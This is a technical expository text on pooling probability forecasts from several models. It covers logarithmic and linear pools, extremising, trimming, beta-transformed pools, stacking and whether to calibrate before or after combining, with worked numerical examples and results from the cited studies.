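*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes how the logarithmic pool suits the log loss as the linear pool suits the Brier score. Taking minus the logarithm of the second formula shows that the pool's log loss is the weighted average of the models' log losses plus ln Z. Unless the models agree, Z is below 1, so ln Z is negative and the pool's loss is lower than that average. For forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, Z is √0.32 + √0.12 = 0.912, which puts the pool's loss 0.092 below the average whether or not the event happens. The linear pool's log loss for the same forecasts was 0.06 or 0.14 below the average, depending on the outcome.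 According to *Information from coincidences* (2026), the logarithmic pool is also the distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecasts.

The usual argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, and a test result then triples the odds. Pooling first, with equal weights, gives odds of √(1/3) = 0.577, which the test raises to 1.73. Updating first gives odds of 1 and 3, which also pool to 1.73, a probability of 0.634. The linear pool gives 0.643 if pooling comes first and 0.625 if updating does. Statisticians call a pool "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference. A theorem quoted in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) implies that, among rules that compute each class's share from that class's probabilities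 alone, only logarithmic pools with weights adding up to 1 are externally Bayesian.

The argument applies when all the models receive the same new evidence, but not when each source has its own data, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out. If both models give 0.25 and only one then receives evidence that triples its odds, the equal-weight pool multiplies the combined odds by √3 instead of 3, so it uses only half the evidence on the log scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the pool as the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence is the average of everyone's evidence, and asks why one would want the average.

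Averaging log-odds is reasonable if all forecasters apply the same reasoning to the same data and make small random errors on the log-odds scale. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, consider this an implausible explanation of why forecasters differ. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that logarithmic pooling, the many-class version of this averaging, can match the Bayesian answer exactly when forecasters start from a common prior, while linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases.

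A simple example is evidence that rules out classes. Suppose four diagnoses have prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One test excludes the fourth, so the first forecaster says 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 and 0. Another test excludes the third, so the second forecaster says 0.5, 0.375, 0 and 0.125. The logarithmic pool gives 0.57, 0.43, 0 and 0, which is correct given both tests. The linear pool still gives the third and fourth diagnoses probabilities of 0.11 and 0.06.

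A single forecast of zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, which does harm when that forecast is a mistake. A forecast close to zero also dominates. Pooling 0.6 with 0.001 gives 0.30 by the linear rule and 0.04 by the logarithmic one, so one overconfident model can ruin the result.

Another weakness of the logarithmic pool, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) discusses, is that its result depends on how one divides the outcomes into classes. For the forecasts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it gives (0.363, 0.274, 0.363), so the first two classes together get 0.637. If we merge those classes before pooling, their forecasts are 0.9 and 0.3, and the pool gives 0.663. The linear pool gives 0.6 either way. No pooling formula can have both this consistency under merging and external Bayesianity.

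### Adding log-odds

If the models have separate evidence, their evidence should add up. Let r be the odds of the event before any evidence. A calibrated model whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of Lᵢ reports odds of oᵢ = r × Lᵢ. If the pieces of evidence are independent within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the combined odds for two models are r × L₁ × L₂ = o₁ × o₂ / r. For M models,

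ln(p/(1−p)) = Σ ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) − (M − 1) ln r.

Every forecast already includes the prior, so the last term removes the extra copies. When the base rate is 50%, ln r is zero and the combined log-odds are the sum of the forecasts' log-odds. For example, two forecasts of 0.25 each have odds of 1/3, so the combined odds are 1/9 and the combined probability is 0.1.

The same two forecasts of 0.25 combine differently at other base rates. If the event happens 10% of the time, each model has raised the odds threefold, from 1/9 to 1/3. Together they raise the odds ninefold, to 1, so the right answer is 0.5. If the base rate is 25%, neither model has changed the odds, and the answer stays at 0.25.

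Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two calibrated doctors who each say that a patient is healthy with probability 0.9, one after reading a scan and the other after reading a blood test. Satopää argues that someone who saw both results would be even more confident. That is true if half of such patients are healthy, and the combined probability is then 0.988. But if 95% are healthy, each result lowers the probability that the patient is healthy, and the two together lower it to 0.81.

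Philosophers discuss the same rule as a response to disagreement. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider someone who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then reads a columnist who says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%, while adding their log-odds gives 73%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that if people then update their other opinions by Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, adding log-odds is the only standard pooling rule under which the order of consulting peers never matters.

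The assumption of separate evidence fails when models share information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and a forecaster who sees it land heads once should give a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same toss, the right combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses of the same coin, both heads, it is 4/5, which is what adding their log-odds gives. The forecasts are identical in both situations, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

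Adding the models' log-odds means counting shared evidence once for every model, just as naive Bayes does with duplicated features. If ten models trained on the same data all predict 0.25 from the same evidence, the rule gives odds of 1 to 59,049. The error grows with each additional model, so the rule is dangerous for large ensembles.

Adding log-odds can also fall short of the best possible rule. In the earlier example with two fair coins, where the event always happens after two heads and never after two tails, two forecasts of 0.25 mean the event is impossible, but adding their log-odds gives 0.1. The error arises because the tosses are independent overall but not within each class. For example, if the event did not happen and the first coin landed heads, the second must have landed tails. Adding log-odds still does better than averaging here, with a Brier score of 0.130 compared with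 0.156, and the best possible rule scores 0.125.

### Pushing the pooled forecast outwards

Most real forecasters lie between these extremes, with some evidence in common and some of their own. Extremising covers the middle ground by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor a:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a × (1/M) Σ ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)).

With a = 1, this is the logarithmic pool, and with a = M it adds the log-odds. One can also extremise the linear pool p̄ with Karmarkar's equation, p̄^a / (p̄^a + (1−p̄)^a). For two forecasts of 0.25 and a = 1.5, both formulas give 0.16.

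Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages need this adjustment. One reason is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose the right forecast is 0.95, which is 2.94 in log-odds, and two people err by 2 in log-odds in opposite directions. Their forecasts are 0.99 and 0.72, which average only 0.86. This effect disappears if one takes the median or, arguably, averages the log-odds.

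The other reason applies whichever average one uses. Each forecaster stays closer to the middle to allow for not knowing what the others know. Together, the forecasts draw on more information than any one of them, but averaging does not remove the caution already built into each.

The right factor depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose that two forecasters each see two tosses of a coin from the basket, both heads, and that they share one of the tosses. Each has odds of 4 and gives a probability of 0.80. Together they have seen three heads, so the right odds are 8 and the right probability is 0.89. Averaging their log odds gives 0.80 and adding them gives 0.94. The right factor is ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5, halfway between 1 for averaging and 2 for adding.

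A general formula follows from the normal model behind Platt scaling. Suppose that M calibrated, equally good models have normally distributed log-odds within each class, with the same variance in both classes, and that the correlation between any two of them within a class is ρ. The right factor is then

a = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

For two models with ρ = 0.5, a is 1.33, and two forecasts of 0.25 combine to give 0.19. Adding models raises a, but it always stays below 1/ρ, which is about 1.11 when ρ = 0.9.

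Overconfident models need less extremising. If two models have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as they should be, combining the evidence requires doubling the average log-odds, and correcting the overconfidence requires halving it. The two corrections cancel, so the plain logarithmic pool is exactly right.

The formula for extremising pushes forecasts away from 0.5, which is appropriate only if the event is as likely as not before any evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, note that a 40% chance of rain in Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, is a more extreme forecast than 30%. To push forecasts away from the prior odds *r* instead, the factor *a* should multiply only the difference between the average log-odds and ln *r*. With a base rate of 10% and *a* = 1.5, two forecasts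 of 0.25 then combine to 0.37, whereas the original formula gives 0.16, which moves them towards the base rate instead of away from it.

### How much to extremise

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar built a model in which the amount of extremising follows from the forecasters' information. An event happens if the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative, is above zero. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pieces, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their pieces in common. The best forecast is easiest to write with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns probabilities into positions on a normal curve:

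Φ⁻¹(p) = A × (1/M) Σ Φ⁻¹(pᵢ), where A = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ) and γ = M / (1 + (M − 1)λ).

If both forecasters see 30% of the evidence and half of it is the same, γ = 1.33 and A = 1.44. Since Φ⁻¹(0.25) = −0.674, the combined value is −0.971, a probability of 0.17. Here is what two forecasts of 0.25 become in other cases:

| Share of the evidence each sees | No overlap | Half in common | Same evidence |
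|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

In the bottom left cell, the forecasters together see everything and both lean towards "no", so the event cannot happen. Overlap has a larger effect than the amount of evidence. Satopää and colleagues recommend extremising more when there are many forecasters, when they are experts and when they have diverse backgrounds, and less when they work together or the question is hard.

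They also prove, within their model, that unless all forecasters use the same information, moving the average of Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) slightly away from zero is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. This does not guarantee an improvement on any particular question.

Satopää and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They used forecasts on 123 questions by 44 "super-forecasters", a group chosen each year from the top 1%. For each question, they estimated δ and λ from the forecasts alone. This is possible because well-informed forecasts tend to lie far from 0.5, and forecasts based on the same information tend to lie close together. They report Brier scores of 0.132 for the linear pool, 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.123 for their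 formula. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.152. Only 23 of the 123 events happened, so the 0.005 gap between the logarithmic pool and their formula could easily be due to chance.

Their account also fits an observation from the same project that extremising generally improved averages, but the average of a team of super-forecasters often needed little or none. These forecasters were well informed and worked in groups, so each used little information that the others did not.

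Sometimes the average should be made less extreme. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts predict whether a borrower will default and initially consider every default rate equally likely. Each has seen two past borrowers, one of whom both have seen. The first expert saw two defaults and says (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. The second saw one and says 0.5. The shared borrower must have defaulted, so together the experts have seen two defaults among three borrowers. The right forecast is therefore 3/5 = 0.6, less extreme than the average of 0.625. If they had seen no borrower in common, there would be three defaults among four borrowers, and the right forecast would be 4/6 = 0.67.

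Since nobody knows the overlap in practice, people usually estimate a from past questions. These estimates can be very imprecise. A forum discussion, *Aggregating forecasts*, quotes a fitted range from 1.161 to 3.921. Two forecasts of 0.25 combine to 0.22 at the lower end of that range and to 0.013 at the upper end. Satopää and colleagues warn that such fitted corrections can overfit. The factor is also valid only for forecasters who overlap as much as those in the fitting data.

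### Trimming

A trimmed pool drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Trimming as much as possible gives the median. Yu, Taylor and Meng list trimming among the alternatives to the linear pool.

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, on the assumption that the most extreme forecasts are mostly mistakes. For example, the mean of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80 is 0.24, but the trimmed mean is 0.12, because the stray forecast of 0.80 no longer pulls the average towards 0.5. If the forecaster who said 0.80 has evidence that the others lack, however, trimming discards the most useful forecast.

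Trimming also cannot accumulate evidence from independent sources. If every forecast is 0.25, the trimmed mean is 0.25, however many forecasts there are. Satopää proves more generally that if calibrated forecasters use different information, a rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they disagree fails to use everything the forecasts reveal. The only exception is a theoretical case that requires infinitely detailed information. The result applies to the linear pool, trimmed means and, for two classes, the logarithmic pool.

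### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting, who proved that the average of differing calibrated forecasts is always miscalibrated, also proposed a repair, which they tried on simulated data and on rain forecasts. It passes the linear pool through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

p = F_{α,β}(w₁p₁ + … + w_M p_M),

where F_{α,β}(x) is the probability that a beta-distributed number with parameters α and β is below x. If both parameters are 1, F leaves the average unchanged. If both are 2, F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. For two forecasts of 0.25 the result is 3 × 0.0625 − 2 × 0.015625 = 0.156, and an average of 0.9 becomes 0.97.

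When α and β are equal, values above 1 push the average away from 0.5 and values below 1 pull it towards 0.5. With α = β = 0.5, for example, 0.25 becomes 0.33. Unequal values also shift all the forecasts in one direction. With α = 2 and β = 1, F(x) = x², which lowers 0.25 to 0.06. With α = 1 and β = 2, 0.25 rises to 0.44. One can fit the weights, α and β together by minimising the log loss on past cases.

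In their simulation, two forecasters each see one of two independent pieces of evidence. If both pieces have variance 1, the expected Brier score is 0.196 for either forecaster, 0.169 for the average of the two forecasts and 0.134 for someone who knows both pieces. A beta transformation with α = β = 7 lowers the average's score to about 0.135, nearly the same as knowing both pieces. When both pieces of evidence equal 1, the transformation changes the average from 0.76 to 0.98, which is the true probability.

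This works well because, in the simulation, the average almost determines the true probability. But no transformation of an average can recover information lost in averaging. Fitting the transformation also requires past cases from the same models. If the models later become more alike, for example because their developers train them on the same new data, the fitted curve will be too steep.

The beta-transformed pool is easily confused with beta calibration, because Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo call it "beta-calibration" in *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions*. Beta calibration corrects a single classifier with a curve derived from the ratio of two beta densities, while the pool applies one beta distribution function to an average. Both can leave forecasts unchanged, and both raise very small probabilities to a power, a for beta calibration and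 α for the pool. But beta calibration has a separate parameter c that shifts the curve, and the two methods give different values for intermediate probabilities. With a = b = 2 and c = 0, beta calibration turns 0.25 into 0.10, while the pool with α = β = 2 turns an average of 0.25 into 0.156.

The transformed pool resembles Karmarkar's equation more closely. Lichtendahl and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish the pool with α = β = 5 from Karmarkar's equation with a = 2.5. At an average of 0.25, the pool gives 0.049 and the equation gives 0.060. To correct more complicated errors, Bassetti and colleagues replace the single beta distribution with a mixture of several, each with its own weights for the models. A mixture with enough components can approximate any continuous calibration curve, but it has many more parameters to fit.

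### Stacking as joint calibration and pooling

The rules so far use a fixed formula and fit at most a few numbers. Stacking instead trains a second model on the base models' outputs for held-out cases. If the second model is a logistic regression on suitable inputs, stacking extends beta calibration to several classifiers.

Suppose that the scores s₁, …, s_M of M classifiers follow beta distributions within each class and are independent within each class. As in the derivation of beta calibration, each classifier contributes a likelihood ratio proportional to sᵢ^aᵢ / (1−sᵢ)^bᵢ. Multiplying the ratios and the prior odds and taking logarithms gives

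ln(g/(1−g)) = Σ (aᵢ ln sᵢ − bᵢ ln(1−sᵢ)) + c,

where g is the combined probability. Since this is linear in the parameters, one can fit it by logistic regression on ln sᵢ and −ln(1−sᵢ) for every classifier. With a single classifier, it is beta calibration.

The scores do not have to be independent. If their joint density in each class is a product of this form multiplied by a factor that is the same for both classes, the factor cancels in the ratio. The regression can therefore account for some kinds of overlap with smaller coefficients. In the normal model above, with two models and ρ = 0.5, the coefficients would be 2/3 instead of 1.

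If aᵢ = bᵢ for every classifier, the formula becomes

ln(g/(1−g)) = Σ aᵢ ln(sᵢ/(1−sᵢ)) + c.

Let A be the sum of the aᵢ, and let wᵢ = aᵢ/A. The right-hand side is then A times the log-odds of the logarithmic pool with weights wᵢ, plus c. This is a weighted logarithmic pool followed by Platt scaling on its log-odds. The rules described above are special cases:

| Rule | A | c |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 1 | 0 |
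| Adding log-odds, prior odds r | M, with every aᵢ = 1 | −(M − 1) ln r |
| Extremising away from the prior odds r | the factor a | (1 − a) ln r |

The linear pool and its beta-transformed version are not special cases, because they average probabilities rather than logarithms.

Stacking can also find weights that would look strange to someone choosing them by hand. Suppose the base rate is 50% and there are three independent pieces of evidence. Model 1 uses the first two, model 2 uses the last two, and model 3 uses only the middle one. Adding the log-odds of models 1 and 2 counts the middle piece twice, so the right rule subtracts the log-odds of model 3, giving that model a coefficient of −1 even though it is perfectly calibrated. Requiring positive coefficients, a common precaution against overfitting, would exclude this solution.

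The base models must not be trained on the cases used to fit the regression, for the same reason that calibration sets must be held out. Lichtendahl and colleagues split about a million mortgages, 8.5% of which ended in default, into ten parts. They forecast defaults in each part with a logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees trained on the other nine. They then trained the combining model on these forecasts for nine parts and tested it on the tenth. On this dataset and one of used-car purchases, a version of the combining model that replaces log-odds with a more flexible transformation was more accurate than the existing pooling rules they compared it with.

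*Classifier Calibration: with application to threat scores in cybersecurity*, by Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio, compared joint calibration of several scores with calibration of a single score. Joint calibration could, for example, combine the scores of a vulnerability monitor, an intrusion detector and an antivirus program, which are on different scales, into one probability of an attack. It had a better Brier score than single-score calibration in most of about 24,000 simulated experiments and on two real cybersecurity datasets. This is expected, because several scores contain more information than one, and it does not show that stacking beats simpler pools of the same scores.

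The main drawback of stacking is its number of parameters, which is 2M + 1 for M classifiers. With five classifiers and 1,000 cases, the estimate d/(2n) gives an expected increase in log loss of 0.0055, which is more than recalibration often gains. If two classifiers give nearly the same scores, the data also determine the sum of their coefficients but barely constrain how it is divided between them, and the fit may give one +5 and the other −4. The combined forecasts then become very inaccurate as soon as the two classifiers start to disagree, for example after an update to one of them. A penalty that pulls the coefficients towards each other prevents this.

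For K classes, the same idea gives softmax(W₁ ln p₁ + … + W_M ln p_M + b), where pᵢ is the list of probabilities from model i and each Wᵢ is a K × K table of weights. With one model, this is matrix scaling. If each Wᵢ has a single weight wᵢ repeated along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero, it is the multiclass logarithmic pool. With five models and ten classes, the full version has 510 parameters, so it needs strong regularization or a very large calibration set.

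## Should one calibrate before or after combining, and should the weights be learned?

The last step should be to fit a calibration map to the combined forecast, because the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident and no earlier step can prevent that. Calibrating each model first is optional, and helps mainly when some models are much more miscalibrated than others. Equal weights are a good default. Learned weights do better when there are many labelled cases, or when the models differ a lot in quality or partly duplicate one another.

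### Three designs

Let p₁, …, p_M be the forecasts of M models for the same case.

- Calibrate, then pool: p = (1/M) Σ gᵢ(pᵢ), where each map gᵢ minimises the loss of its own model.
- Pool, then calibrate: p = g((1/M) Σ pᵢ), where the single map g minimises the loss of the pool.
- Joint fitting: p = (1/M) Σ g(pᵢ), where g acts on every model before the averaging but minimises the loss of the pool.

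If the maps are temperatures, calibrating first takes M parameters and the other two designs take one.

The table compares the designs by log loss on the earlier example with two fair coins, where each forecaster sees one coin and the calibrated forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75. In the middle column, both forecasters are overconfident and give 0.1 and 0.9. In the last column, one is calibrated and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99. Every calibration map is a temperature scaling.

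| Design | Both overconfident | Only one overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.399 | 0.431 |
| Calibrate, then pool | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Pool, then calibrate | 0.347 | 0.407 |
| Joint fitting | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Calibrate, pool, calibrate again | 0.347 | 0.347 |

No rule can do better than 0.347 here. Calibrating the forecasters before averaging them is worse than averaging them uncalibrated, because their overconfidence was offsetting the underconfidence that averaging adds. Joint fitting uses this offset by picking a temperature close to zero, which makes each forecaster almost certain and badly overconfident alone, but makes their average right.

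In the last column, applying a temperature to the pool corrects only part of the error. When the coins differ, the right forecast is 0.5, but the overconfident forecaster pulls the average to 0.62 or 0.38. Calibrating both forecasters first gives them equal influence, and a second calibration then removes the average's underconfidence.

The order matters less for other pools. The logarithmic pool averages log-probabilities, so dividing them all by the same temperature before or after averaging gives the same result. Stacking on log-odds already fits a slope for each model, so Platt scaling each model's log-odds first changes nothing unless the stacking fit includes a penalty.

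### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

In 2020, Rahaman and Thiery compared the plain average with all three designs on five image datasets. They trained 30 networks on each dataset, with as few as 1,000 images, and fitted the temperatures on 50 to 500 held-out images. They also used mixup, a training method that blends random pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Pooling before calibrating did about as well as joint fitting, and both beat calibrating first. The plain average was not competitive, and replacing it with a median or a trimmed mean did not consistently improve the results.

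When the networks were trained with mixup, larger ensembles were more miscalibrated. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of the plain average rose from 7.3% for a single network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, although the Brier score kept falling. Applying a single temperature to the pool of fifteen cut the ECE to 3.2% and lowered the Brier score further.

Calibrating first also did worst among the ensembles on the full CIFAR-100 training set, without mixup. (These Brier scores are sums over the 100 classes.)

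| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.411 | 1.17 | 9.8% | 70.8% |
| Single network, calibrated | 0.396 | 1.07 | 2.1% | 70.8% |
| Plain average | 0.308 | 0.782 | 5.9% | 78.4% |
| Calibrate, then pool | 0.331 | 0.859 | 13.2% | 78.4% |
| Pool, then calibrate | 0.303 | 0.770 | 3.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the gain came from averaging. Temperature scaling after averaging lowered the log loss by only 0.012, whereas calibrating the networks before averaging raised it by 0.077.

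Xixin Wu and Mark Gales studied the same question in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, using 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images and ensembles of ten networks of the same type. Each pair of figures gives the ECE and the log loss.

| Ensemble | No calibration | Calibrate, then pool | Pool, then calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.55%, 1.974 | 3.24%, 1.964 | 2.19%, 1.929 |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.54%, 0.670 | 2.08%, 0.691 | 1.83%, 0.685 |
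| DenseNet-121 | 1.58%, 0.631 | 1.62%, 0.631 | 1.56%, 0.632 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.22%, 0.623 | 1.88%, 0.613 | 1.82%, 0.612 |

For LeNet, which classified only 49% of the images correctly, pooling first was clearly better. For DenseNet-121, which got 83% right, the order made no measurable difference because the plain average was already well calibrated. For DenseNet-100, both orders lowered the ECE but made the log loss worse, probably because Wu and Gales chose the temperatures to minimise ECE instead of a proper score.

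The networks in each of these ensembles had the same design and training recipe, so they were probably miscalibrated to a similar degree. Calibrating them individually helps least in that case.

### A bound on accuracy

Wu and Gales also prove that an average cannot be more accurate than its members are on average if mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the average itself. A model's confidence is the probability it gives its top class. For each case, no member gives the class picked by the average more than its own top probability, so the average's confidence cannot exceed the mean confidence of the members. Because mean confidence equals accuracy, the same limit applies to accuracy.

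Combining calibrated models can still improve accuracy, because the bound holds only if the plain average is also calibrated with no map applied to it, and it usually isn't. If calibrated members form a more accurate average, that average must be underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 table above, averaging the calibrated networks raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%, so the average had to be underconfident by about 7.6 percentage points or more. Its ECE was 13.2%. A map applied to the pool can raise its confidence, so the bound no longer applies.

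The bound also applies only to accuracy. In the coin example, the average of the calibrated forecasts has an accuracy of 75%, the same as each forecaster, but averaging the forecasts and then recalibrating lowers the Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.125.

### Tuning for the ensemble instead of its members

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, also applied joint fitting to training. They used ensembles of four or eight networks to classify photographs (CIFAR-10), chemical compounds (NCI1), forest types (Covertype) and news articles (AG News). For each task, they compared settings chosen for the members with settings chosen for the ensemble. This table gives the ensembles' ECE and log loss when 2% of the training data was held out for fitting temperatures.

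| Dataset (held-out cases) | No temperature | One per network | One shared, fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 0.009, 0.130 | 0.012, 0.132 | 0.006, 0.129 |
| NCI1 (66) | 0.033, 0.440 | 0.053, 0.449 | 0.049, 0.456 |
| Covertype (9,300) | 0.003, 0.085 | 0.002, 0.085 | 0.002, 0.085 |
| AG News (2,400) | 0.020, 0.234 | 0.038, 0.239 | 0.021, 0.234 |

Separate temperatures made the ensemble's log loss worse on three of the four tasks. The shared temperature was safer, but it lowered the log loss by at most 0.001 and raised it on NCI1, where only 66 compounds were available for fitting. Fitting one parameter to 66 cases should add about 1/(2 × 66) = 0.008 to the log loss, and the measured increase was 0.016.

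Holding out more data leaves the networks less to train on. With 20% of CIFAR-10 held out, the log loss of the uncalibrated ensemble rose from 0.130 to 0.145, a far larger change than any choice of temperature produced. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1% to 5% usually worked best.

They gained more from early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops falling. Basing the decision to stop on the ensemble's loss instead of each network's own let the networks train longer. The members usually became more overconfident, but the ensembles had lower log loss and made fewer mistakes. Fitting a temperature afterwards gave no significant further gain.

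Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared joint temperature scaling with pooling before calibrating and found nearly identical results, though only in a single run. Pooling first is simpler. It works with any pool, and a temperature on the pooled forecast cannot change the predicted class.

Calibrating before combining is still in use. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) fits a temperature to each of six models and averages the calibrated probabilities, but does not recalibrate the average.

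### When recalibrating the pool does harm

Recalibrating the pooled probabilities can still make them worse if there is little data to fit the recalibration map. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the German credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers. They averaged the two models' probabilities and recalibrated the average on separate cases, with isotonic regression as their default method. The log loss of the average rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

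That was a single split of the data, and an unlucky one. Over 100 random splits, the means were:

| Forecast | Log loss before | Log loss after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| Random forest | 0.501 | 0.549 | 0.166 | 0.168 |
| Average | 0.496 | 0.601 | 0.165 | 0.171 |
| Stacking | 0.504 | 0.589 | 0.167 | 0.171 |

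The Brier scores barely changed while the log losses jumped, which suggests that a few forecasts moved close to 0 or 1 and turned out wrong. If the software limits forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, a wrong forecast at either limit has a log loss of 6.9, so such errors in 1.5% of cases are enough to raise the mean log loss by 0.1. Isotonic regression is known to produce such extreme forecasts on small calibration sets, and a map with one or two parameters would probably have raised the log loss much less. The averaged forecast also needed little correction, since its estimated calibration loss was 0.007 on the Brier score, and even that includes noise from the fitted map.

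Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, derive a general rule for pooled forecasts of quantities. The expected gain from recalibration equals the pool's miscalibration minus whatever miscalibration remains afterwards, so the gain is negative if the recalibration map fits badly. They forecast exchange rates and US inflation, where the miscalibration changes over time. A map fitted once corrects only the average past error, so they update it after every outcome. Developers who pool classifiers should likewise refit the map when they replace a model or change the weights.

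### The forecast combination puzzle

Learning the weights raises the same problem, because they too must be estimated from limited data. Economists have long observed that weights optimized on past data often do worse on new data than equal weights. *Forecast combinations* credits Stock and Watson (2004) with naming this the "forecast combination puzzle". According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson found that the best weighting schemes often adapted to the data little or not at all.

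The usual explanation is estimation error, and two models are enough to show it. Let w be the weight on the first model, L₁ and L₂ the two Brier scores, and D the mean squared difference between the forecasts. The earlier formula for the score of a weighted average can be rewritten as

L(w) = L(w*) + D(w − w*)², where w* = 1/2 + (L₂ − L₁)/(2D) is the best weight.

Using equal weights instead of w* therefore costs D(1/2 − w*)², which equals

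(L₂ − L₁)² / (4D).

Someone who doesn't know w* can estimate it from n labelled cases by least squares, regressing Y − p₂ on p₁ − p₂. If the size of the pool's errors is unrelated to how much the models disagree, the variance of the estimated weight is about L(w*)/(nD). Multiplying by D gives the expected cost of the estimation error:

L(w*) / n.

Learned weights do better only if this is smaller than the extra error from using equal weights. Suppose that the better model has a Brier score of 0.100 and that D is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1 between the forecasts.

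| Score of the weaker model | Best weight on the better model | Cost of equal weights | Cases needed for learned weights to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 0.55 | 0.000025 | 3,900 |
| 0.104 | 0.70 | 0.0004 | 250 |
| 0.110 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 40 |

In the second row with only 100 cases, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.31. It exceeds 1 about one time in six, which gives the weaker model a negative weight. With M models, estimating M − 1 free weights adds about (M − 1)L(w*)/n to the loss, so the number of cases needed grows with the number of models. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) repeats a warning from Smith and Wallis that estimated "optimal" weights may not even improve on the individual forecasts.

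Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. *Forecast combinations* reports that Elliott (2011) derived limits on that gain and showed that it is often too small to offset the estimation error.

Because the curve L(w) is flat near its minimum, the gain from using the best weights is also hard to detect. In the second row, the best weights beat equal weights by 0.0004 on average, but the difference on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.013. Detecting the gain at two standard errors takes about 4,000 test cases, 16 times as many as it takes to learn weights that do as well as equal weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) proves a general version of this result for standard tests of forecast accuracy. A non-significant result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

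Part of the puzzle comes from using the wrong combining method. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes combining "for adaptation", which aims to match the best single model without knowing which one it is, from combining "for improvement", which aims to beat them all. Methods for adaptation put most of the weight on one model, so they do worse than equal weights when averaging would have helped. Methods for improvement estimate many weights, which wastes data when one model is best. The paper suggests adding the simple average to the candidate forecasts, so that the combining method can fall back on it.

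### When learned weights pay

Learned weights help most when the models are very unequal. Wu and Gales combined their four types of network using the weights that minimised log loss on held-out data: 0.02 for LeNet, 0.19 for DenseNet-100, 0.30 for DenseNet-121 and 0.49 for Wide ResNet. The weighted pool had a log loss of 0.577, while the best single type had 0.612 after calibration. Applying a temperature to the weighted pool lowered its log loss to 0.570 and nearly halved its ECE, even though the individual types had already been calibrated. The estimation error was negligible because there were 5,000 held-out images and only three free weights.

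The other good reason is redundancy. Suppose the coin example has five calibrated forecasters, four of whom see the first coin and one the second. All five have the same Brier score, 0.1875, so weighting them by their scores would give each 0.2. The first coin would then get four-fifths of the weight, and the pool would score 0.1675, compared with 0.156 if the weight were split equally between the coins. Finding the equal split requires fitting the weights to the pool's loss, because the individual scores don't depend on which forecasters see the same coin.

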